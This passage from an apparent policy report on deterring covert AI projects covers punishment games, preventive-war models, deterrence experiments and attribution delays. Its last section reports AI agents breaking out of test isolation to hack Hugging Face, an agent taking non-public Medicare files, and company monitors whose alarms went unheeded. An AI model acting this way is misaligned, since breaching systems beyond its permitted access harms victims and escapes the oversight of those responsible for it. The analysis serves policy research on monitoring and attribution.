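*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) does include time in its model, by building a sequential test into a repeated game. Each player promises to choose among its actions at random, with agreed probabilities. The others see only the action chosen, so one unusual choice does not prove cheating. They keep a running test of each player's record, and once the evidence of cheating in any test is strong enough, everyone switches permanently to punishment.

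Similarly, anti-doping authorities use the Athlete Biological Passport to track an athlete's biological measurements over time, and they impose sanctions once natural variation becomes a sufficiently unlikely explanation.

The players set a limit on the chance that honest conduct will ever trigger punishment, however long the game lasts. A stricter limit makes cooperation more valuable, because honest players have less to fear, but it raises the upper bound on the average time to detection. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% increases the part of the bound that depends on it by about half. The size of the deviation matters more, since halving it at least quadruples the bound. Players must be more patient when detection is slower, as in the games with observation lags.

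This guarantee covers only players who cheat in the same way from the start. The test uses a player's whole record, so someone with a long honest past can cheat for some time before the averages shift enough to show it. Capitaine and colleagues propose a second version that divides the game into batches and tests each one separately. It deters any pattern of cheating, but a cheater may go unpunished until the end of the batch, and there is no longer an overall limit on false punishment.

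Detecting small deviations slowly does little harm in this game because small deviations bring small gains. But a covert AI project might stay small for several years and still end in a decisive advantage, in which case the violations that the test takes longest to find could be among the most dangerous.

### Hidden build-up and preventive war

A government that expects to learn the truth too late may attack on suspicion. Political scientists have studied such preventive attacks mostly with nuclear programmes in mind. Their models start from the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war is costly and both sides could usually do better by agreeing on the likely outcome without fighting.

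Robert Powell argued in 2006 that such bargains often fail because of a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise to be moderate later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. A simplified example with invented numbers shows when this leads to war.

Two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today the declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war, so war is worth 60 to it and 20 to the rising state. The rising state will therefore accept a settlement that gives it 20 and the declining state 80.

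If the rising state's chance of winning later grows from 30% to 80%, it will then demand at least 70, leaving at most 30 for the declining state. The declining state does better by attacking now and getting 60. If the chance grows only to 50%, the rising state will demand 40, and the declining state can still get 60 without a fight. The break-even shift is 20 percentage points, because a shift of that size moves as much value as a war would cost the two states together. (The example leaves out whatever the declining state receives before the shift.)

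Powell's argument applies when both sides can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments. If those investments are perfectly visible, peace prevails in their model because the rising state knows that a large build-up would provoke an attack. If the build-up can stay hidden, the rising state may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

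How much suspicion is enough for an attack depends on the size of the shift and the chance of learning about it in time. In an extension of the territorial example, the declining state does not know whether the other state is secretly building up. Attacking now is worth 60 to the declining state whether or not its suspicion is correct. If it waits and the other state is innocent, it keeps its settlement of 80. If the other state is guilty and proof arrives in time, it can still attack for 60. If proof arrives too late, it gets whatever the stronger rival leaves, which is nothing if the rival has gained a decisive advantage. The table gives the level of suspicion above which attacking at once is better.

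| Result of the build-up | No chance of proof in time | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state's chance of winning reaches 50% | Never attack | Never attack | Never attack |
| Rising state's chance of winning reaches 80% | 40% | 57% | 87% |
| Rising state gains a decisive advantage | 25% | 40% | 77% |

A state that fears a decisive advantage and has no hope of getting proof in time will therefore attack once it thinks there is a 25% chance that the other state is guilty. If evidence accumulated at the rate in the earlier example, suspicion would grow from 10% to 25% in a little over two months. Bad luck or one convincing forgery could raise suspicion of an innocent state to that level. Good monitoring protects innocent states because a rival that expects proof in time can wait for it.

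In the table, the decision is a choice between attacking now and waiting for proof. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) let the suspicion develop over time. One state can invest in nuclear weapons, and the other imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Without a non-proliferation deal, the observer attacks only when success seems imminent. In Bas and Coe's formal proofs, the chance to attack ends when the weapons are finished. After that, the observer always offers terms that the new nuclear state accepts, and no war occurs.

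In Bas and Coe's model, chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. Sometimes the programme succeeds before the observer expects it to, which they call surprise proliferation. Sometimes the observer overestimates the programme's progress and starts a mistaken preventive war. Both outcomes can follow from sensible decisions based on the information available.

An observer has reason to wait until the last moment, because the programme may stall or the observer may learn that its fears were exaggerated. But to wait that long, it needs some idea of how close the programme is to success. If a covert AI project could go from mediocre results to a decisive advantage in a few weeks, an observer that saw only quarterly reports would have to attack early or accept a high risk of being too late.

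Uncertainty about future power can also promote peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticizes earlier models of commitment problems for assuming that states know about power shifts in advance. In its own model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities and continually revise their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than the earlier models predict. Uncertainty thus makes war more likely if governments imagine a huge hidden shift and less likely if they doubt a large one is coming.

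### Mistakes and reversible measures

In the territorial example, a mistaken attack leaves the declining state 20 worse off than if it had kept the settlement. A real attack might also kill people who had broken no agreement, lose the state allies or provoke other states to arm. If these harms add another 20 to the loss and timely proof is impossible, the suspicion needed to attack rises from 40% to 57% for the large power shift, and from 25% to 40% for a decisive advantage. A government that ignores harm to foreigners will attack on less suspicion than would be best for the world as a whole.

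Mistakes of this kind are a practical concern. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they suspected it of hiding weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the nuclear programmes that other states targeted were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Safeguards do not prove that a programme was innocent.

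A government could instead begin with measures it can reverse. It might demand an inspection when it is 30% sure who the culprit is, suspend chip exports if the suspect refuses, and consider force only at 95%. A mistaken export ban does much less harm than a mistaken bombing, so it makes sense to require less confidence for the ban.

Early measures are most useful if they slow the suspected project as well as hurting its owner. In the example at the start of this section, the government reaches 30% suspicion after 2.7 months. If it then imposes an export ban that halves the rate at which advantage arrives, the chance that advantage comes before the government reaches 95% suspicion falls from 58% to 42%. Using force at 70% suspicion would reduce that chance only slightly more, and the ban lets the government keep the stricter 95% standard for force. The same reasoning would apply to sabotaging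 an AI project, provided the damage stayed limited and repairable.

Measures described as "reversible" can still have lasting effects, though. A government can lift an export ban quickly, but it can't give an innocent company back the time it lost. A demand for inspection also warns a guilty party, which may hide its work better or hurry to finish.

Giving a defender a less destructive way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence, according to a model by Baliga and colleagues. If using this option by mistake does less harm, the defender may be tempted to use it in doubtful cases where it would previously have chosen the harsher response. Potential attackers expect this and attack more often. Adding a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence in the model, but Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections to such threats, including the danger of making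 nuclear first use seem normal.

The problem arises when the mild measure replaces the severe one. It is less serious when the government would otherwise have done nothing at the point where it imposes an export ban, as in the example. A government could also commit in advance to using force at 95% confidence, whatever milder steps it had already taken.

Bas and Coe later modelled negotiations to stop a nuclear programme and concluded that states are most likely to reach a deal either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one depends on the threat of immediate conflict and must be more generous to the state with the programme. If that state expects the more generous offer, it will refuse the early deal and keep building.

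## Experiments on delayed punishment and uncertain culprits

The models in the previous sections assume that defectors and punishers respond to delay and doubt by calculating what serves them best. Researchers have tested how students, probationers, survey respondents and officials in simulated crises actually respond, though none of these subjects could escape punishment by winning.

### Speed of punishment for ordinary offences

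In his review of crime research, Tyler ranks the speed of punishment as less important than its certainty but more important than its severity. Not every study supports that order. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, but its speed did not. Severity had less influence on students who were more focused on the present.

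A court can take away a drunk driver's licence as easily after six months as after one, so the wait plausibly hardly mattered. A delay would also hardly matter to a state whose rivals could still impose an embargo whenever they identified it.

Nagin and Pogarsky also found that the consequences a conviction would have outside the legal system deterred students at least as much as the legal penalties. This probably carries over to AI companies, which could lose customers and staff over a violation before any regulator acted. Such losses would shorten the response delay but not the attribution delay, because customers also have to find out who was responsible.

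The best-known field test of swift punishment is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which Judge Steven Alm started in 2004 for drug offenders and others likely to violate probation. According to the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys' *Hawaii HOPE Guide*, probation usually involves infrequent drug tests, slow results and rare sanctions, but a sanction can mean months or years in prison. Under HOPE, probationers received a clear warning and then typically spent a few days in jail for each detected violation.

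In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) compared probationers randomly assigned to HOPE with others on ordinary probation. The HOPE group had far fewer positive drug tests and missed appointments, and police arrested fewer of them over the following year. Their jail stays for probation violations were more frequent but shorter, and added up to about as many days as the others served. They spent about a third as many days in prison for revoked probation or new convictions. According to NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, courts sentenced them to an average of 138 days of incarceration that year, compared with 267 days for the others.

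Similar programmes spread across the United States, and the federal government authorized a larger trial. In *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied more than 1,500 probationers at four sites, again randomly assigned to HOPE or ordinary probation. They concluded that HOPE was unlikely to produce better outcomes at lower cost for broad classes of moderate- to high-risk probationers. At two sites, more HOPE probationers than ordinary ones had their probation revoked.

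Lattimore and colleagues describe the implementation as very good to excellent, so poor execution does not easily explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that each trial compared HOPE with ordinary probation as practised locally. If officers at the four sites already responded to violations fairly promptly, HOPE had less to improve. Closer monitoring also uncovers more violations, so HOPE probationers could lose their probation more often even if they behaved no worse. The Hawaiian programme may also have benefited from a judge committed to his own idea. The two trials do not provide enough evidence to separate these explanations.

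Neither trial isolates the effect of delay, because HOPE made punishment faster, more certain and milder at the same time. Identifying the culprit was also easy, since each drug test belonged to a named person. The closest parallel in AI would be a regulator that frequently inspects registered data centres and imposes a small, automatic penalty for each breach. HOPE is some reason to think this could work on companies that the regulator can still inspect and penalise, but the replication is a reason not to expect too much. Neither trial is much evidence about covert projects that nobody is inspecting.

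### Delay in a laboratory game

In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2021), Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues isolated the effect of timing with a card game played by 296 people at a Harvard laboratory. In each of 28 rounds, a player guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn, earning 10 points for a correct guess and 4 for a wrong one, with ten points worth a dollar. In four of the rounds, the player could cheat by looking at the card first. Each act of cheating could cost a medical charity $5.

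An investigation had a 25% chance of catching each act of cheating. A player who was caught lost 10 points and sat out a round. Cheating was still worth about 6.5 points on average, compared with 4.2 for playing honestly. By the same arithmetic, playing honestly would have been worth more only if the chance of being caught exceeded 41%.

The experimenters varied how long players waited to learn the result of the investigation, which resembles an attribution delay, and how long they then waited for the penalty, which resembles a response delay.

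| Player learns the result | Penalty takes effect | Chances to cheat that players took | Rate of repeat cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| At once | 3 rounds after cheating | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| After 2 rounds | 3 rounds after cheating | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| After 2 rounds | 5 rounds after cheating | 37.5% | 15.2% |

The longest delay deterred cheating as well as the shortest, although players who merely discounted later penalties would have cheated most when the penalty came last. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that people dread waiting under uncertainty. But waiting for the result was not enough by itself, because players who waited two rounds for it and then paid the penalty promptly still cheated at half their opportunities.

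There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The two middle groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the group in the third row differed only marginally from those in the first and last. When men and women were analysed separately, timing had a significant effect only for women. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so even the longest delay was only minutes long, and players received all their money at the end. Hardly anyone noticeably discounts a dollar over ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a government would discount an embargo two years away.

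The dread of discovery might also affect a government running a covert project, which has to wonder for months whether its rivals have noticed. However, players in the card game could do nothing to change the outcome while they waited, whereas the government's project makes progress in the meantime.

Buckenmaier and colleagues also found that players who had already cheated were more likely to cheat again if they had paid a penalty, apparently to make up their losses. If governments behave similarly, punishing a defector that can still start another project could encourage it to try again.

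### Support for retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

Doubt and delay also affect the punisher. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans read scenarios about cyberattacks on the United States and chose whether to retaliate, and against whom. In a typical question, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was behind one attack and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was behind another. The scenarios also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

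Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the size of the drop depended on the suspect's identity and the respondent's political party. A government under public pressure may therefore punish a rival on evidence it would consider too weak against an ally. This would make it more likely to punish an innocent rival and would give a guilty ally more time.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied how long an attack took to discover, how certain it was who was behind it, how large it was, and whether it was a cyberattack or a physical one. Late discovery and uncertain attribution both reduced public support for retaliation. A physical attack that was as hard to discover and attribute as a cyberattack also drew less support. The scale of the attack made no detectable difference.

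This suggests that delay can weaken deterrence even if the culprit never gains an advantage, because the victim becomes less willing to punish. In the earlier model of a race between attribution and advantage, if late discovery halves the chance that the government will punish, the threatened punishment must be twice as large to have the same deterrent effect.

Public opinion is only one influence on a government, and it may matter little in an autocracy. The surveys also covered attacks whose damage was already done. A covert AI project that is still running remains a threat, so discovering it late might alarm the public more than discovering an old intrusion. But the project may have no visible victims to make people angry.

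Doubt can also lead people to punish the innocent. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, group members contributed to a common fund and then faced punishment based on signals of who had contributed. Depending on the version, the signals were correct always, three-quarters of the time or half the time. When a single authority did all the punishing, instead of every member, perverse punishment (the punishment of people who cooperate) stopped, but cooperation did not increase. States have no such authority over them, so the version in which members punish one another more closely resembles their situation.

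### Attacks that the culprit can deny

A culprit can also avoid some punishment by denying an attack that everyone attributes to it. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested this with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read about an armed or cyber attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or one with no stated sponsor. Cadets could then choose a physical strike, a cyber operation or sanctions against either the insurgents or a state. They could also denounce the attack or do nothing.

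When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% of the cadets wanted a physical strike on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, even though 71% of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Most cadets preferred to punish the insurgents, partly because they feared a wider war with Iran.

Sukin and Hedgecock also found that deniable attacks made escalation more likely, though milder. About 41% of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5% after an armed attack. Some of this difference arose because a physical response to a cyberattack counted as escalation, while cadets who read about an armed attack had fewer options that could count. But chance alone does not explain the results. After a cyberattack by insurgents sponsored by Iran, 54% escalated, compared with the 43% expected if cadets had chosen at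 random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% did, compared with an expected 29%.

The cadets' reluctance to strike the sponsor matters for AI because a government could run a forbidden project through a nominally private company. Its rivals might know the government was behind the project and still punish only the company, which the government could replace. The cadets were responding to a small attack, though, and might have been less restrained towards a state that threatened their country's survival.

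Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a bare denial helps the culprit when the evidence against it is clear. *Denying the Obvious*, which studied attacks that were secret in name only, found that denials reduced the public's desire to escalate. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect.

### Officials in simulated AI crises

RAND has put officials and analysts through exercises in which they must respond to an AI-related attack without knowing who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such exercise in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the others were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

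At the start, a cyberattack has taken control of vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers were AI agents acting outside anyone's control.

Participants preferred incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could therefore end up confronting a country whose help it needed.

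Participants mentioned some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Governments could take these steps during an attribution delay without accusing anyone. The steps would limit the damage from an attack but would not slow a covert project in an undiscovered data centre.

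Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. But in the surveys, uncertainty about the culprit made people less willing to retaliate. This may be because the surveys described a single past attack, while participants in the exercise expected another. A suspected bid for decisive advantage resembles the exercise because waiting for proof could be dangerous, as in the models of preventive war.

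RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs, and its analysts drew their conclusions from discussion notes, so these exercises were not controlled experiments. The culprit's identity was revealed on schedule after a week, so the exercises also could not show how long officials would wait for it.

RAND has since run exercises with other kinds of AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed AI model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In such a case, investigators might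 identify the model quickly but need much longer to find the people using it.

Other exercises simulate the race for advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* run over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These games are closer than the other studies to the situation of a state seeking a decisive advantage, but the lessons come from the facilitators' experience of the games, and the paper does not compare games with fast and slow attribution.

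## How long attacks have taken to attribute

Governments have traced enough attacks to show how long attribution takes in practice, at least when the culprit is a familiar adversary. They usually publish when the damage occurred, when they named a culprit and when they announced a penalty, but rarely when they became confident enough to act, which is when attribution delay ends. Public records therefore tend to make attribution look slower than it was and the response look quicker.

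### Six attacks by governments

The dates below come from official statements, criminal charges and victims' accounts. Each attribution date is the date of the first formal accusation by a government that then imposed or obtained the penalty. Other governments and private researchers often blamed the culprit earlier.

| Attack | Start | Detection | Public attribution | First punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
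| Lockerbie bombing | 21 December 1988 | Same day | 14 November 1991: Britain and the US charge two Libyans | 15 April 1992: UN sanctions |
| Sinking of the *Cheonan* | 26 March 2010 | Same day | 20 May 2010: South Korea names North Korea | 24 May 2010: South Korea cuts off most trade |
| Sony Pictures intrusion | September 2014 | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014: the FBI names North Korea | 2 January 2015: US sanctions |
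| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Same day | 19 December 2017: the US names North Korea | 6 September 2018: US sanctions and criminal charges |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Same day | 15 February 2018: Britain and the US name Russia | 15 March 2018: US sanctions |
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 April 2021: the US names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 15 April 2021: US sanctions and expulsions |

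Four of the attacks were detected immediately. An airliner fell on the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, broke in two and sank with 46 of its sailors. WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread between computers on their own, disabled machines around the world within hours. By contrast, the intruders at the film studio Sony Pictures spent about two months in its network before they wrecked it.

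The SolarWinds intrusion took much longer to detect because the intruders wanted to spy rather than cause damage. They hid their tools in updates to a widely used network-management program. The security company FireEye discovered the intrusion in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network, about fifteen months after the intruders first entered SolarWinds' systems. About four-fifths of the attribution delay passed before anyone detected the intrusion.

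A covert AI project would resemble SolarWinds in this respect, since its owner also wants nobody to notice. *Attribution and Operational Art* (Floyd 2018) treats such delays as something an attacker can plan. Detection "starts the clock" on the victim's response, so the attacker's first task is to delay detection and its second is to delay attribution.

Once an attack was known, public attribution took from 25 days for Sony to almost three years for Lockerbie. American investigators attributed the Sony attack quickly because they already knew a lot about North Korea. The FBI pointed to code and internet addresses that North Korea had used before, and the New York Times reported in January 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years. Several independent security researchers doubted the accusation at the time, partly because the government would not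 show its best evidence.

South Korea had to recover evidence from the seabed before it could attribute the sinking of the *Cheonan*. Salvage crews lifted the two halves of the ship in April, and on 15 May a trawler dredging the site brought up parts of a torpedo. Five days later, investigators from South Korea and four other countries blamed North Korea.

The wreckage at Lockerbie lay across hundreds of square miles, and investigators first suspected a Palestinian group with Iranian backing. Their attention shifted to Libya in 1990, after forensic examiners matched a fragment of circuit board to a timer that a Swiss company had supplied to Libya. Prosecutors also wanted evidence that would stand up in a criminal court. Before that shift, in September 1989, a bomb destroyed a French airliner over Niger and killed 170 people. A French court later convicted six Libyans in their absence. If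 the verdicts in both cases are right, Libya bombed a second airliner while investigators were still working on the Lockerbie bombing.

An earlier attack shows how much the time needed for attribution depends on the confidence required. In April 1986, a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed three people. American officials had intercepted Libyan messages about it, and the United States bombed Libya ten days after the bombing. A German court did not convict anyone of the attack until 2001, when it convicted four people.

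### Private confidence and public naming

Part of each delay is technical, lasting until investigators know who carried out the attack, and the rest is political. News reports on WannaCry and NotPetya give a rough idea of how long each part lasted.

Three days after WannaCry appeared, a Google researcher pointed out that it shared code with earlier North Korean tools. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the National Security Agency had linked the attack to North Korea with moderate confidence. A British minister blamed North Korea in October, and the White House followed in December. Six months passed between the internal assessment and the American accusation, though some of that time may have gone into raising confidence to a level the White House was willing to act on.

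The political delay is clearer for NotPetya. Ukraine, which suffered most of the early damage, accused Russia within four days. In November 2017, the CIA concluded with high confidence that Russian military intelligence was responsible, according to a Washington Post report from January 2018. If so, American analysts needed at most about five months, and their government took another three to say so publicly. Several allied governments blamed Russia within a day or so of each other, so the American government spent at least some of that time preparing a joint accusation.

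A government may also hesitate because it has no penalty ready. When Tom Bossert, a White House adviser, blamed North Korea for WannaCry, he said President Trump had already used almost every lever short of starving the North Korean people. The Treasury imposed sanctions specifically over the attack nearly nine months later.

American agencies called the SolarWinds campaign "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January 2021. A new president took office two weeks later, and his administration announced its formal attribution only when it had sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats ready to announce on the same day.

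Needing other countries' agreement can cause further delay. South Korea could cut off trade with North Korea on its own, and did so four days after its investigators reported on the *Cheonan*. Persuading other countries was harder, and in July 2010 the UN Security Council issued a statement that condemned the attack but did not blame North Korea.

It may also be unclear whom to punish. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that criminal hackers sometimes take direction from the state that shelters them, and that some are government hackers who are moonlighting. Investigators who identify such a group may still need to show that the government ordered the attack.

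When a government is trying to stop a project before it succeeds, the date it becomes privately confident about who is responsible matters more than the date it makes the accusation. Once confident, it can quietly block shipments or warn the defector through diplomats before it has persuaded anyone else. It needs to name the defector publicly mainly for measures that require allies, such as a broad trade embargo.

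### After a nuclear explosion

No government has had to trace a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, so published estimates of how long this would take rest on laboratory practice and on tests by states that were easy to identify. In 1949, an American plane collected debris from the first Soviet test five days after the explosion, and President Truman announced the finding twenty days later. In 2006, the United States took a week to confirm from air samples that North Korea had tested a nuclear device, although North Korea had announced the test the day it happened.

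After a nuclear attack on a city, forensic scientists could estimate the size of the explosion within hours from seismic and other instruments. Radioactive debris would then show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and give some idea of its design. To trace the material to a particular country, analysts would compare it with samples or records from known reactors and enrichment plants.

In 2008, a joint working group of the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science expected this work to take from days to weeks or longer, and warned that leaders would face pressure to act before the results were in. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for intercepted nuclear material sets out analyses to complete within 24 hours, one week and two months. Intercepted material is an easier problem because it has not exploded.

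Laboratory tests would identify the material but not who handed it over. A state could claim that thieves had taken it, and analysts could not match a bomb to a plant without samples or records from that plant. Intelligence about the attackers would therefore matter at least as much as the debris.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that tracing a nuclear terrorist attack to a state sponsor would be easier than it looks. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 36 of the 37 terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally over a decade. Few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and few of those sponsors have nuclear material, so identifying the group would leave only a few countries to consider. Their figure doesn't show how quickly investigators identified the perpetrators, but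 a victim that still had nuclear forces could wait for the answer before retaliating.

### AI systems as attackers

Several recent attacks involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In each of the three cases in the table, the company that developed the AI identified the culprit.

| Case | Start | First noticed | Culprit identified | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Not published | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | By 13 November 2025, by Anthropic | 13 November 2025, to the public |
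| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September, to the agency responsible |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 13–16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | 21 July, to the public |

A group of hackers that Anthropic named GTG-1002 used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, closing accounts and warning victims. In November, it announced with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, which China denied. Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do, whereas each victim could see only its own network. However, Anthropic published little of the evidence connecting the group to China, so outsiders had to trust its judgement.

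In the 2026 cases, the agents belonged to their developer, OpenAI. Nobody at the company told them to attack anyone, so the attacks were failures of control rather than deliberate violations. The cases still show how quickly a victim can trace an AI agent to its owner.

On Saturday, 11 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, described an intrusion by autonomous agents that the company had detected earlier in the week and reported to law enforcement. The company's own AI tools had worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it said would usually take days.

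The tools reconstructed what the agents had done but could not identify whose agents they were. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. It might have been a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

The evidence needed to attribute the intrusion was in OpenAI's records. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity, and its investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its own models were responsible. Attribution took nine days from the start of the intrusion, less than in any of the six government attacks.

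Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, states that OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's August account, its own alert revealed the problem, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face. If the complaint is right, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out if the victim had not reported the attack.

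OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. By its own timeline, an agent in training first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team saw this kind of behaviour that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's security team dealt with a related fault on 5 July without understanding what the agents had been doing. The delay was nearly eight weeks, counted from 26 May, and for most of that time someone at the company had some of the relevant information.

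METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined the attack at OpenAI's request. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own investigation.

Attribution was much slower after an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and on 19 June the agent retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents that a minister released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

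OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days and had known about it for at least 29. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where the agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later. The team confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

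According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach. OpenAI already knew that the agent was its own, so technical difficulty cannot explain that part of the delay.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic announced its breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The tests involved went back to April, so the earliest of these breaches may have taken more than three months to become public.

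### Logs and willingness to disclose

A developer that records everything its agents do can identify its own agent almost as soon as it looks in the right place. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the developer has no reason to look. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's public statement and an internal alert gave the developer a reason within days. Nobody had complained about the Medicare portal breach, so OpenAI had to find it among billions of runs.

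Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such records with the model's developer. If an unknown group had attacked Hugging Face this way, the company's investigators would have had to rely on traces left in their own systems and on the outside services the agents used. They might still have identified the attackers, but nothing in the case suggests they would have done so in nine days.

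OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notifying victims was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Such a law would have shortened the time between OpenAI finding the Medicare breach and reporting it, but not the time OpenAI took to find it.

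A government running a covert AI project would have the most complete logs and strong reasons to keep them secret. Its rivals would be more likely to get records from other sources, such as a company that rented computers to it or a former employee. The nine days at Hugging Face therefore show how fast attribution can be when the culprit cooperates, but are a poor guide to how fast rivals could expose one that doesn't.

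### Unsolved cases and the lack of a deadline

A list of attributed attacks leaves out those that nobody attributed. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations of the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines in February 2024 without naming a culprit, although Germany continued its own. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist and named another, Bruce Ivins, in August 2008, after he killed himself. A National Research Council committee later concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

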